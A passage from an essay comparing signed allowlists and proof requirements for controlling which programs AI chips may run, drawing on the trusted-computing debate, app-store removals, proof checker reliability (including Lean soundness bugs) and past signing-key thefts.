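People argued about a similar power over personal computers more than twenty years ago. Microsoft, Intel, IBM and others were promoting "trusted computing", which added a security chip to the PC. The chip recorded hashes of the software as the PC started, and released certain decryption keys only if the hashes matched expected values. It could also certify to a remote server which software the PC was running, a feature called remote attestation.

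In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson (2003) warned that whoever controlled the trusted computing infrastructure would gain a huge amount of power. Programs could download blacklists and delete or refuse to open any file on them. He expected political use to develop gradually. First the police would get a court order against a picture of child abuse, then someone suing for libel would get one against a document, and eventually a dictator's secret police would delete everything a dissident had written on the system.

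In his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Richard Stallman worried that programs would keep downloading new authorisation rules after people had bought their computers. Microsoft or the US government could then make every computer refuse a document it disliked. Under some versions of the plan, he wrote, every program would need approval from the maker of the operating system.

Defenders replied that the critics had misunderstood the design. David Safford, an IBM researcher giving his own views, pointed out in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA/Palladium/DRM* (2002) that the chip only answered requests and could not stop a program from running. He added that its specification contained no list of approved or revoked software, and that owners could switch it off. Microsoft (2003) denied that its own version would force people to run only approved software, saying that the new security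 features played no part in starting Windows or ordinary programs. It accepted, however, that an individual application could demand a signed licence before running.

Anderson agreed that owners could switch the chip off, but said they would then lose the keys to their protected files and perhaps the use of their bank accounts. He thought these losses might become intolerable by 2008.

In *Trusted Computing* (2003), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Seth Schoen took a middle position. He agreed with the defenders that the design did not require anyone to block programs, and thought PC users would rightly reject having to get an authority's approval. But he objected to remote attestation. When Microsoft's MSN website briefly turned away other companies' browsers, people got in by making their browsers identify themselves as Microsoft's. With attestation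 that trick would fail, and any website with enough market power could dictate what software its visitors used.

The critics were too pessimistic about PCs but more accurate about phones. In a 2015 postscript, Stallman called the PC chips of the time harmless, but thought the locks on many phones were as bad as he had expected. By 2022 he was worried about PCs again, because newer chips supported remote attestation. Some banking apps already wouldn't run on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android, because they relied on a Google service that checks for an official version.

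The defenders' main argument was that their chip only measured software and left the owner to decide what ran. Nobody proposing a signed allowlist for AI chips can use that argument, because the allowlist restricts what the owner can run, which the defenders promised their chip would not do.

### Apps that Apple removed

Apple has long had this kind of control over iPhone apps. In October 2019, during mass protests in Hong Kong, it removed HKmap.live, an app on which people marked the positions of police. The Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, had just attacked Apple for offering it. Apple said that the app broke local law and that it had verified with a Hong Kong police unit that people had used the app to ambush officers. The map remained available as a website, and Michael Tsai (2025) recalls in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store* that Apple noted iPhone users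 could still add the site to their home screens.

People used the ICEBlock app to report sightings of officers from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants. It had no website or Android version that they could use instead. Apple removed the app in October 2025, citing information from law enforcement about safety risks, after the Department of Justice complained that it put officers at risk. A gunman had attacked an ICE office in Dallas the month before. *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents' safety* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Apple gave the same reason again in September 2026 and said that the Trump administration was among those who had raised it. Tsai notes that Apple also bans apps for sharing the locations of drink-driving checkpoints, although as far as he knows neither kind of app is illegal.

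ICEBlock's developer sued federal officials in December 2025, but the clearest remedy came in a related case. The government had pressed Apple to remove Eyes Up, an app that an Indiana man had built to archive ICE activity. He and the founder of a Facebook group about ICE sued, and a judge found that the demands to remove Eyes Up had probably violated the app developer's First Amendment right to free speech, according to AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026). In November 2026 the government agreed to stop pressing Apple and Meta, and the judge's temporary order against it became permanent, according to Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026).

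The First Amendment restricts the government and does not require a private company to distribute an app, so Apple may still reject one for its own reasons. An American developer would therefore have a stronger legal claim against a government agency that refused to sign a program than against Apple. A developer in a country without independent courts would have little chance of winning a claim against either.

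In all these cases Apple removed an app from its store, which is milder than making phones refuse to run it. Tsai guesses that people who already had ICEBlock could keep using it but couldn't update it or move it to a new phone. An authority for AI chips could go further and revoke a program that chips had run for years.

There would also be no website to fall back on. HKmap.live stayed available on iPhones because Apple had approved the phone's browser, which can display almost any site. An authority for AI chips would avoid approving such open-ended software, because people could run forbidden workloads inside it.

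### Google's identity checks

Google is moving some control from its store to the phone. Under rules it announced in 2025, Android developers must verify their identity with Google, even if they distribute their apps through another company's store. The rules took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on September 30, 2026, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*. A worldwide rollout begins in January 2027 and will extend over several months to every source of apps on certified Android devices, according to Simons (2026) in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*.

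Google made this decision itself and says that it wants to improve security and stop scammers. The campaign Keep Android Open objects that developers must sign a contract, pay a fee and hand over government identification. Phone owners will be able to opt out, although the campaign says on its website that they won't. An owner can switch on a setting, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. The phone will then accept apps from unverified developers for seven days or indefinitely.

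Google says the apps already registered account for over 99% of installations, so most people will notice little. But the developers with the most to fear from identifying themselves, such as the author of an app for dissidents, are likely to be among those who haven't registered. Google's rule blocks an app because Google doesn't know who wrote it, regardless of what the app does or expresses. This still counts as censorship by the definition above, though a mild form because owners can override the block.

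### What a proof requirement takes out of the authority's hands

Under a signed allowlist, the signer can base the decision on anything, including the author's nationality or a minister's request. A proof checker receives only the program, the proof and the specification. If two people submit the same program and proof for the same launch, they get the same result, whoever they are. Anyone with a copy of the checker can also check the result in advance.

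If phones had run any app with a proof that it could not read other apps' data, ICEBlock could probably have met that rule. Apple might still have dropped it from the store, but people could have installed it from elsewhere. To stop phones from running it, the Justice Department would have needed a new rule in a public specification.

That rule would have been hard to write, because on a phone a report about an ICE officer is a pair of coordinates and a short message, much like a report about a pothole. A rule that blocked all reports in that format would also have blocked delivery and taxi apps, whose makers would have objected strongly. Dickson's point that nobody can formalise harmful speech is a weakness of a proof requirement as a defence against misinformation, but here the same difficulty protects speech that a government dislikes.

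A proof requirement also lets developers keep their code confidential. The chip itself checks the program, so a company need not send its GPU kernels, which may be valuable trade secrets, to an outside authority. Reviewers for a signed allowlist have to read the code. They learn what people are working on before it is released, and a government could use that knowledge to pressure developers. The authority could sign a hash without seeing the program, but then it would not know what it had approved. Reviewers could instead work on the developer's premises and take no copies, which would protect the code but still reveal the project.

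Some developers would lose this confidentiality in practice. A small group that could not write its own proofs would probably pay an AI company to do so, and the company would see the code and could decline the job. If only a few companies could prove difficult programs, a government might pressure them much as it pressured Apple. They would have less power than Apple, though, because the chip would accept a proof from anyone else who found one.

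### How a censor could use the specification

A specification can ban a lawful activity. NVIDIA's mining limit, for example, applied to every buyer of the card, even though mining Ethereum was legal in most countries. A government could similarly use a specification to ban retraining published models, which would stop harmless research along with anything dangerous.

A proof requirement could also be used to censor a single model. Suppose a government denies a historical massacre that a popular open-weight model describes accurately. The government could put the hash of the model's weights on a blocklist and require a proof that every program checks its model against the list. This is far easier to formalise than a ban on descriptions of the massacre. People could get around the blocklist by changing a single weight. The government's obvious response would be to permit only approved models,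 and the proof requirement would then enforce a signed allowlist of models.

Such a rule would be public and apply to everyone, but it would still be censorship because its purpose is not safety. The government would no doubt call it a safety rule. Apple and the Justice Department both cited safety when Apple removed ICEBlock from the App Store.

A specification can also require an identity, for example by forbidding any program to start work until it has checked a certificate from a registered developer. Proving that a program makes this check would be fairly easy, and the result would be Google's rule without the 24-hour workaround.

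Rules can also exclude people by making compliance expensive. Anderson predicted that anyone adapting Linux for trusted computing would have to pay for a laboratory evaluation "expensive enough to keep out the free software community". Safford had dismissed an earlier version of this prediction as speculation, because the trusted-computing group did not certify code. If proofs were required, they would be the main expense, and a large company can spread that cost over far more customers than a volunteer project can. A government that wanted to shut out small groups could require proofs that programs compute exactly the right results, even where proofs of memory safety would be enough, and this would be hard to distinguish from ordinary caution.

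Whoever controls updates can add any of these rules later. By then developers may depend on the chips, and Stallman warned that people in that position have to accept any new terms. Anderson's prediction about court orders could also apply, and each new clause might look reasonable on its own.

### Enforcement without officials

Tegmark and Omohundro want chips to enforce the rules automatically, so that nobody can bribe the enforcers. Under a dictatorship, replacing human reviewers with a proof checker also removes officials who might have quietly signed a dissident's program out of sympathy or leaked a secret order.

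Anderson raised a similar concern about copyright. He cited a British lawyer's remark that people tolerate copyright law only because nobody enforces it against most petty infringers. He feared, for example, that hardware enforcement would stop blind people from using screen-reading software on electronic books, even though no sensible police force would prosecute them for it.

Omohundro discussed the political danger in *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023), an interview with the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads. The segment "Risks of totalitarianism" takes up about two and a half minutes of a roughly two-hour conversation. That is very little for a proposal that would give whoever writes the specification control over every compliant chip.

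The danger of censorship also depends on how many chips the rules cover. Aarne and Petrie would apply their rules only to the most powerful AI chips, and they think consumer GPUs could probably be exempt. A dissident could then publish freely and run a modest model at home, but could not train a large one without permission. This protection might shrink as consumer GPUs improve, because a regulator would have good safety reasons to cover them too.

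### Which safeguards would help?

The trusted-computing debate produced one strong safeguard, giving owners control. Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* proposed letting owners make their PCs give inaccurate attestations, so that websites couldn't punish them for their choice of software. Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012) contrasted a chip that comes with a fixed set of trusted keys with one whose owner chooses them. Google's 24-hour procedure is a slow version of the same idea. Owner control can't work for AI chips if the rule exists to restrain their owners.

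Threshold approval across rival parties can help, but it has opposite effects under the two schemes. A high threshold makes programs easier to block under a signed allowlist. Under a proof requirement, where only changes to the specification need approval, it makes bans harder to add. With five parties, the numbers are:

| Signatures required | Parties needed to block a program under a signed allowlist | Parties needed to add a ban under a proof requirement |
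|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

The last column assumes that the old specification stays in force when the parties disagree, instead of expiring as it could under the flexHEG plan. Rival governments might also agree on what to censor, such as tools for anonymous communication.

Dividing the hardware between rival blocs does more to stop one bloc from secretly permitting code than to stop it from blocking code. In the design with two security processors, a bloc could lock the other bloc's chips by making its own processor disagree on purpose. Aarne and Petrie reject a simpler arrangement, in which each bloc builds the processor that governs the other's chips, because deliberate flaws in the licensing mechanism might let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

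A public log like Apple's would reveal unfair refusals only if it recorded submissions as well as approvals. The authority could give each developer a signed receipt with the program's hash and the date, then publish a decision and a reason within a fixed time. Outsiders could then count the refusals and see which submissions had gone unanswered. To check whether the authority treated some groups worse than others, they would also need to know who had submitted programs, which could expose the people most at risk.

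Under a proof requirement, the log could hold every version of the specification, so everyone would see a new ban as soon as it appeared. But publicity may not stop the ban. Apple removed the ICEBlock app even though the Justice Department's pressure to do so was public almost immediately.

A scheme could guarantee a minimum of permitted use even if every approver wanted a ban. Aarne and Petrie describe their fallback rules as a kind of bill of rights. To serve that purpose, the rules would have to override the current specification, not just replace an expired one. They also could not mention people, models or purposes. For example, they might let any program run on up to 16 chips as long as it stayed within its own memory. That would protect a small group running an unpopular model, but not a group that needed thousands of chips.

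Appeals would also work differently under the two schemes. Under an allowlist, a developer whose program is refused a signature must find out why and perhaps show that others were treated better. Under a proof requirement, a court could read the disputed clause in the specification and rule on it for all developers at once. But a court can order its own country's authority to sign one program within days, while removing a clause from an international specification may require the consent of governments outside the court's jurisdiction.

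## How large is the checker, and how reliable is it?

In both schemes, code on the chip or on a protected processor beside it makes the final decision on whether a program may run. A flaw in this code could let any program run, so designers want it to be short enough for people to examine line by line.

### What each scheme needs on the chip

A signature check needs a hash function and some arithmetic on large numbers. TweetNaCl, a cryptography library described by Bernstein and colleagues in 2014, provides both and fits into 100 tweets of 140 characters, even though it also includes encryption. It uses the Ed25519 signature scheme, whose designers measured 273,364 processor cycles for one check in an optimised version, or about 0.09 milliseconds at 3 GHz. Hashing a large program takes longer.

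The code around the arithmetic can be larger. If the authority lets companies sign their own programs, the chip must also read certificates that link each company to its key. The usual certificate format, X.509, has many optional fields, and the code that reads them can contain mistakes. In 2022 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, fixed a buffer overflow in code that handled email addresses in certificates. A chip could avoid this risk by storing a few public keys directly and accepting signatures in only one fixed layout.

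A revocation list needs little code but a lot of memory. With a 32-byte hash for each entry, a list of 10,000 revoked programs takes up 320 kilobytes. Personal computers typically reserve about 32 kilobytes for Secure Boot's list, and the response to the 2020 GRUB2 flaw used about 10 kilobytes of that.

Enforcing a proof requirement takes a specification, a model of the chip, a procedure that turns programs into formulas, and a proof checker. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003), Appel, Michael and colleagues tried to make all of this as small as possible for SPARC processors. They avoided needing a separate procedure for producing formulas by having each proof refer directly to the processor's instructions. Their checker was 803 lines of C, more than half of which only read the input. The logic, processor model and safety rule took another 1,865 lines, 1,465 of which described the processor.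 The processor model was nearly twice as long as the checker, and a GPU model would have to cover much more.

General-purpose checkers are larger. In a February 2025 discussion, Floris van Doorn, a mathematician who works with Lean, guessed that Lean's official checker had about 20,000 lines (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

| Software | Approximate lines | Language |
|---|---|---|
| TweetNaCl, including encryption | Under 1,000 | C |
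| Metamath checker | 300 | Python |
| Appel and colleagues' checker | 803 | C |
| The same, with logic, processor model and safety rule | 2,668 | C and a logical language |
| Sun's checker for BPF | 5,000 | C |
| Cai and colleagues' checker for BPF | 6,600 | C |
| Lean's official checker | 20,000 | C++ |

These line counts are hard to compare across languages. One line of Python can do the work of several lines of C, and the Metamath checker also needs a Python interpreter, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long. Even within one language, shorter code isn't always safer. Cai and colleagues' checker is longer than Sun's, but it comes with a proof that it works.

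### A 5,000-line checker for a 500,000-line solver

The work behind Sun's Linux patches is the fullest test of supplied proofs in a widely used operating system. Hao Sun and Zhendong Su presented it in 2025 at SOSP, a leading operating systems conference, and won a best paper award.

With this system, when Linux's verifier cannot show that an instruction in a BPF program is safe, it traces back to the earlier instructions that matter and records exactly what they compute. From this record it builds a formula that would be true only if the program could reach that point and do something unsafe. It then pauses and sends the formula to a solver outside the operating-system kernel, which looks for a proof that the formula can never be true. Such solvers have more than 500,000 lines of code, but nobody has to trust them, because a checker of about 5,000 lines inside the kernel tests the proof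 before the verifier continues.

In one of Sun's examples, the verifier rejected a nine-instruction program that could never break the rule it was rejected for. Linux forbids reading a register that does not yet hold a value, and the program does this only if an earlier result is −136. To compute that result, it takes a random 32-bit number and copies the sign bit into every position, which gives −1 for a negative number and 0 otherwise. It then keeps only the bits that are also 1 in −134, so the result is always −134 or 0. The verifier treated each bit of the result as separately unknown, so it could not rule out −136, which differs from −134 only in having a 0 where −134 has a 1.

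The solver, cvc5, produced a 715-step proof of 17,244 bytes. The program's nine instructions take up 72 bytes, so the proof is about 240 times as large as the program, compared with about three times in Necula and Lee's experiment.

Sun's checker has 50 rules to keep proofs shorter. In theory, a smaller checker with only two rules could handle any proof of this kind. Sun's checker reads each proof once from start to finish. Proofs in Sun's tests ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took just under three seconds to check. The patches set a maximum proof size of 8M, according to syzbot, an automated testing service for Linux, so the largest proof was about as large as the checker allows.

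In these tests, Linux accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously refused. Starovoitov asked where the 512 came from, since Sun had published about 1,500 compiled files. Sun answered that there were 1,588 files, many compiled from the same source with different settings, and that the 512 were those that led the verifier through different analyses. Starovoitov had also noticed that many of the failures were similar. The 79% success rate therefore doesn't predict the rate for programs that developers will write in future, and a few improvements to the verifier might get some of the same programs accepted without proofs.

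The existing verifier, which has more than 20,000 lines, also remains in the trusted computing base. It still settles every check it can without help and generates the formula to be proved for the rest. If it generates the wrong formula, a valid proof of that formula does not show that the program is safe. Sun's first set of patches changed about 1,400 lines of the verifier and contained only a 440-line outline of the checker. An AI chip would need its own formula-generating code that can handle programs with thousands of threads.

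Linux's developers have been slow to adopt the idea. Starovoitov described his first response, in November 2025, as "not a review yet". A year later, Cai and colleagues still had to add Sun's patches to a pre-release version of Linux 6.19 to test the system.

### A narrower language for certificates

Earlier researchers tried to replace the Linux verifier altogether. Nelson and Wang (2021) proposed that programs outside the kernel should produce complete proofs for a small checker inside it. Cai and colleagues report that the proofs were very large and that the project ended. *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, asks developers to annotate their source code. A compiler then passes the annotations and proofs to a lightweight checker, which checks the finished program.

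*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), from a group at the Technical University of Munich, proposes a certificate language designed only for BPF. Each certificate would contain facts that the verifier now has to discover, such as loop invariants and limits on memory addresses. For a loop that reads a network packet, the certificate might state how the loop counter relates to the current position in the packet and to the packet's end. The checker would confirm that this relation holds when the loop starts, that each pass preserves it and that it makes every memory access safe. The checker would never search for an invariant, and fixed limits would cap the size of the certificate and the work of checking it.

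This seems a better model for AI chips than Sun's. Programs that multiply matrices are mostly loops with regular memory accesses, so a language with a few kinds of statement about block numbers, thread numbers and loop counters might cover many of them. The hard part is agreeing on the safety rules that the language assumes. Fink calls this a central design problem for BPF, because the rules have to cover every function a program may call and keep up with changes to Linux. Chip makers would face a similar task with each new generation of chips.

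The Munich group has an early prototype that works on a subset of BPF programs and did particularly well on the larger ones. The group proposed a talk about it for a Linux developers' conference in Prague in October 2026. As of August, the conference website listed the talk as unscheduled and had no slides or results.

### Signature code that accepted a blank signature

Signature checks are short and well studied, but programmers still get them wrong. In April 2022 Neil Madden, a security researcher, disclosed a flaw that made Java versions 15 to 18 accept a blank signature as valid for any message.

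The flaw affected ECDSA, a common signature scheme in which a signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. Let *z* be the hash of the message, *G* a fixed point on a mathematical curve and *Q* the signer's public key, which is another point on the curve. To check a signature, a program computes the point

(*z*/*s*)*G* + (*r*/*s*)*Q*

and accepts if the point's first coordinate equals *r*. The scheme works with remainders after division by a prime number *n*, where dividing by *s* is the same as multiplying by *s* to the power *n* − 2. If *s* is zero, this power is also zero, so Java did not report an error. With *r* and *s* both zero, the two terms vanished and the first coordinate came out as zero, which matched *r*.

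The signature scheme's standard requires the checker to reject zeros before doing anything else. Developers left that test out when they rewrote the code for Java 15, and Oracle released a fix about a year and a half later. One test with a blank signature would have revealed the mistake. A chip with the same mistake would have run any program that came with two zeros as its signature.

### Mistakes in the checks on BPF programs

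Linux's verifier has had more complicated bugs, often in how it calculates the range of values a number can take. In 2020 Manfred Paul, a security researcher, used one to gain full control of an Ubuntu computer at the hacking contest Pwn2Own. The verifier calculated the range of a 64-bit number's lower 32 bits using only the lower 32 bits of the number's minimum and maximum. If the number could be anything from 1 to 4,294,967,297 (2³² + 1), both results were 1, so the verifier treated the lower bits as always equal to 1, even though the number could be 2.

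Researchers have since spent several years applying automated verification to this part of Linux. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues found that some of the verifier's range calculations are wrong on their own, but that a later step shared by all of them corrects the results. The verifier is safe as long as nobody removes or bypasses that step.

Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in Sun's proof checker, which has independent rules and was supposed to be simpler to get right. Some rules accepted any equation without checking it, and those unchecked steps made up 7.2% of the steps in ordinary valid proofs. Other rules contained mathematical errors, and a few could make the checker read or write the wrong memory, although Sun's tests found no memory errors.

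One bad rule simplified comparisons between products. To decide whether *y* × *a* is less than *x* × *a*, it compared *y* with *x* and reversed the answer if *a* was negative. This is correct for ordinary whole numbers but not for numbers that wrap around. For example, with 8-bit numbers, let *y* = 64, *x* = 0 and *a* = 2. Then *y* × *a* is 128, which wraps around to −128 and so is less than *x* × *a*, which is 0. The rule gives the opposite answer, because 64 is not less than 0. Anyone could therefore use the rule to prove that a true statement equals a false one, and from that contradiction prove anything. Cai and colleagues used it to build a 13-step proof that the checker accepted for any formula.

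The solver can make mistakes too. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how a misplaced overflow check could make cvc5 give wrong answers. Sun's system does not use that part of cvc5, and a bug in a part it does use would only produce a bad proof, which a correct checker would reject.

### False proofs in Lean

Lean's logic and the code that checks it are both far more general than those of Sun's checker. Between July and September 2026, people using AI found at least five ways to make Lean's official checker accept a proof of a false statement.

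The first did not matter much for outside proofs, because it worked only if an attacker's program ran in the same process as the checker, where the program already had simpler ways to cheat. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

The second was more serious. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because its checker failed to examine one part of certain nested definitions. Lean's front end, which translates what people write, does examine that part, but Kumar's proof bypassed it and gave the faulty definition directly to the checker. A chip would be exposed in the same way because it would receive finished proofs from strangers. According to The Lean Language Reference's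 *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could be exploited even with comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

An independent checker can fail too. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes Lean's developers on what happened with nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust. Nanoda checked the part that Lean had missed, but Kumar's proof still got past a week-old version of it through an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had just fixed. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

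In September Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more flaws, which he had found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes them. One involved the test for whether two expressions are equal. The test sometimes fails to recognize equal expressions, which is harmless by itself. But to save time, the checker also combined earlier results, so if *A* equalled *B* and *B* equalled *C*, it treated *A* and *C* as equal even where the test would have failed to match them. The result then depended on the order of the comparisons, and an attacker could arrange them to prove something false. Another flaw was in memory management rather than logic. Lean counts how many places refer to each object in memory, and by making that count overflow, an attacker with 18 gigabytes of free memory could corrupt the object and obtain a false proof. Nanoda also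 accepted the false proof based on the third flaw, so two checkers written by different people had the same flaw.

Other cases had causes outside the core checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsensical proof as correct because of a flaw in a function that extracts part of a text. Lean also has an optional command, native_decide, that settles a proof step by compiling and running a program. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the command adds the whole compiler to the trusted computing base, and that people have used it to prove false statements by exploiting compiler bugs. A chip should refuse proofs that use native_decide.

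These cases suggest that a signature check is more reliable than a proof checker today. A signature check's input is short and has a fixed form. A proof can be millions of steps long, and an attacker can use AI to search for a combination of steps that the checker's designers never considered. The difference in reliability is smaller if the proof checker has only a few dozen simple rules, especially if someone has proved that the checker is correct.

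### Checkers with proofs of their own

Cai and colleagues wrote their replacement for Sun's checker together with such a proof. They first wrote a simple version in Lean and proved that whenever it accepts a proof, the formula from the verifier is impossible. They then wrote a version in a restricted form of C and proved that it accepts only what the Lean version accepts and has no memory errors. A third proof shows that the C version's use of time and memory grows no faster than the length of its input. This prevents an attacker from tying up the machine with a short proof that takes hours to check. The second and third proofs come to about 65,000 lines, or ten for every line of C.

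Despite the extra assurance, the new checker was 1.3 times as fast as Sun's overall inside Linux, and it checked 98.6% of proofs in 12 to 13 microseconds each. Its memory use peaked at 9.5 megabytes for the largest proof, compared with 8.5 for Sun's. That could be too much for a small security processor. The new checker rejected the forged proofs and handled 64 million deliberately altered ones without crashing.

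The checker is also easy to extend, because its 164 simplification rules are stored in a table and each has a separate proof. Cai and colleagues added 13 rules by writing 633 lines of Lean, without changing any of the checker's C functions. A chip maker could likewise build the checker permanently into hardware and update only the table.

People must still trust the verifier to write the right formula, the definitions of arithmetic and C to be accurate, and the C compiler to translate the checker correctly. They must also trust Lean, which Cai and colleagues relied on heavily because AI systems helped write the proofs. The 2026 bugs are a smaller concern here than on a chip, since Lean's developers say that the September flaws, for instance, required deliberately constructed input. Lean also checks the proofs once, in advance, on ordinary computers, so anyone can repeat the check with other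 checkers. Lean Kernel Arena compares 36 checkers, some of them variants of one another. In the site's *Test "mathlib"*, the fastest took 63 seconds to check Lean's entire mathematical library, a 5.9-gigabyte file.

Other projects remove some of these assumptions. In 2022, Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues presented Candle, a checker for a logic called HOL. Candle is proved correct down to its machine code, so nobody has to trust a compiler. *Lean4Lean* (2026) presents a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean, and some first proofs about it. This checker runs 20% to 50% slower than the official one. It also had the bug that Kumar exploited, because its treatment of such definitions is adapted from the official checker.

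Using any checker means trusting its logic, but safety rules require only the fairly weak assumption that the logic is free of contradictions, as *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains. A typical safety claim is that no input ever makes a program break a rule. If the claim is false, some input breaks the rule, and anyone can prove that by working through the program step by step. A logic that also proved the claim would contradict itself. So if the logic is free of contradictions, every safety claim of this kind that it proves is true, at least for the model of the chip.

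Proofs of this sort are also available for signature code. The Chrome and Firefox browsers already use cryptographic arithmetic with machine-checked proofs. Verifying a complete signature check is a much smaller job than verifying a proof checker. Verifying Java's signature check against a specification that required *r* and *s* to be nonzero would have exposed its mistake.

### Moving most of the checking off the chip

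Succinct cryptographic proofs could make the code on the chip smaller. A developer would run a full proof checker on an ordinary computer and produce a short certificate showing that the checker had accepted the proof. The chip would verify only the certificate. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh built a system of this kind for Lean in *zkPi* (2024).

To make the certificate, the developer's software writes out the checker's whole run as a long list of equations. It then computes a short fingerprint of all the values in the equations, so that nobody can change those values later, and answers randomly chosen questions about them. Someone who had cheated would almost certainly give a wrong answer.

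Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that anyone can check such certificates in milliseconds to seconds, but that producing them takes much longer. Their figures are for certificates that an AI computation followed its declared steps. For a model with 13 billion parameters, certifying one pass over 2,048 tokens takes 803 seconds and produces a certificate smaller than 200 kilobytes. Certifying one step of fine-tuning takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A chip that only decides whether to admit a program would need one certificate for each version of the program instead of one for each run, so the time needed to produce certificates would be less of a problem.

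The certificates also rest on cryptographic assumptions, which ordinary proofs do not need. Some types assume only that the hash function is secure, as a signed allowlist already does. Others use elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. The equations must also describe the full proof checker correctly, and the method must be sound. In 2018 an engineer at the company behind Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses such certificates, found a mistake in the published method that would have let people create counterfeit coins undetected. The mistake had been there since the currency launched in 2016.

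## What happens when a key is stolen or the checker has a flaw?

A chip can check that a signature was made with a particular key, but not who used the key. A thief who copies a signing key can therefore approve any program on every chip that accepts that key, until the authority notices the theft and the revocation reaches those chips. The thief could secretly sign programs for one data centre, sell signatures to several data centres, or publish the key so that anyone can sign programs.

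### How companies have lost their keys

AI chips don't yet have keys for approving users' programs, so the evidence comes from personal computers, a games console and the web.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, installed drivers with valid signatures from Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company. The attackers had signed one of them in January 2010. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered the worm in June, after a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting, and VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate on July 16. Within days researchers found another Stuxnet driver with the signature of JMicron, a second Taiwanese company, and VeriSign revoked that company's certificate too.

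In December 2010, a group of hackers announced that Sony had made a mistake in producing signatures for the PlayStation 3, which let outsiders calculate its secret keys without a break-in. Within weeks, one of the most important keys was online, and people could then run unofficial software and pirated games. Sony switched to new keys in an update in January 2011, but it could not change the old key in consoles it had already sold, and owners who declined the update could still run any software.

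In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and demanded, among other things, that the company remove the limit on Ethereum mining from its graphics cards. The group then published two of NVIDIA's certificates for signing Windows software, along with their keys. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them so that old hardware would keep working. Within days researchers found malware carrying NVIDIA's signature. Microsoft advised administrators to write policies listing which NVIDIA drivers to allow.

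The theft from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of PCs and circuit boards, was harder to repair. In April 2023, MSI disclosed a break-in by attackers who demanded $4 million and later published its files. The security company Binarly found that the files included firmware signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116 products. Boot Guard checks the first code a PC runs, using a key whose hash the manufacturer has burned permanently into the hardware. MSI therefore couldn't replace the Boot Guard keys in machines it had already sold. An AI chip would have the same problem if its authority's only key were fused into it.

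In 2024 Binarly reported a flaw it called PKfail. A firmware supplier had given PC makers a test key labelled "DO NOT TRUST", which they were supposed to replace. Many didn't, and hundreds of products from well-known brands shipped with it between 2012 and 2024. The secret half of the key had leaked onto a public website. Anyone who had it and already controlled an affected PC could change which signers that PC accepted. To fix the flaw, each manufacturer had to issue new firmware and each owner had to install it.

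In October 2026, a researcher found a larger case, in which anyone could work out eight signing keys of eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority that the main browsers trusted. Each key should have been a random number about 116 digits long. *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that one was 4 and others were 56 and 115. Six of the keys were for certifying websites and two for certifying software, according to *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* (Kumar, 2026). eMudhra had created the keys in April 2025, and two independent audits missed the fault.

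The researcher proved possession of all eight keys by signing a short message with each. Firefox and Chrome blocked the keys on October 17, the day they received the report, and Apple and Microsoft followed within three days, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Jackson, 2026). eMudhra revoked the certificates within 14 hours of the discovery and said it had found no misuse. But many other programs ignore revocation notices and need a software update to block the keys. Programs that aren't updated may keep trusting them until the certificates expire in April 2040.

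The public learned about the NVIDIA and MSI key thefts because extortionists published the keys. A government that stole a key to run forbidden programs in its own data centres would have good reason to keep the theft secret. A public log of approvals, like Apple's, would help expose the theft only if someone outside those data centres saw a signed program that was missing from the log.

### Revocation on chips that are offline

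Revoking a stolen key safely requires a second key. If one key both approved programs and signed revocations, the chip couldn't distinguish the authority's messages from the thief's, and the thief could lock out honest owners by revoking the authority's replacement key. The usual remedy is to keep a root key offline and use it only to replace the working key. The chip also needs spare root keys in case someone steals the first root key.

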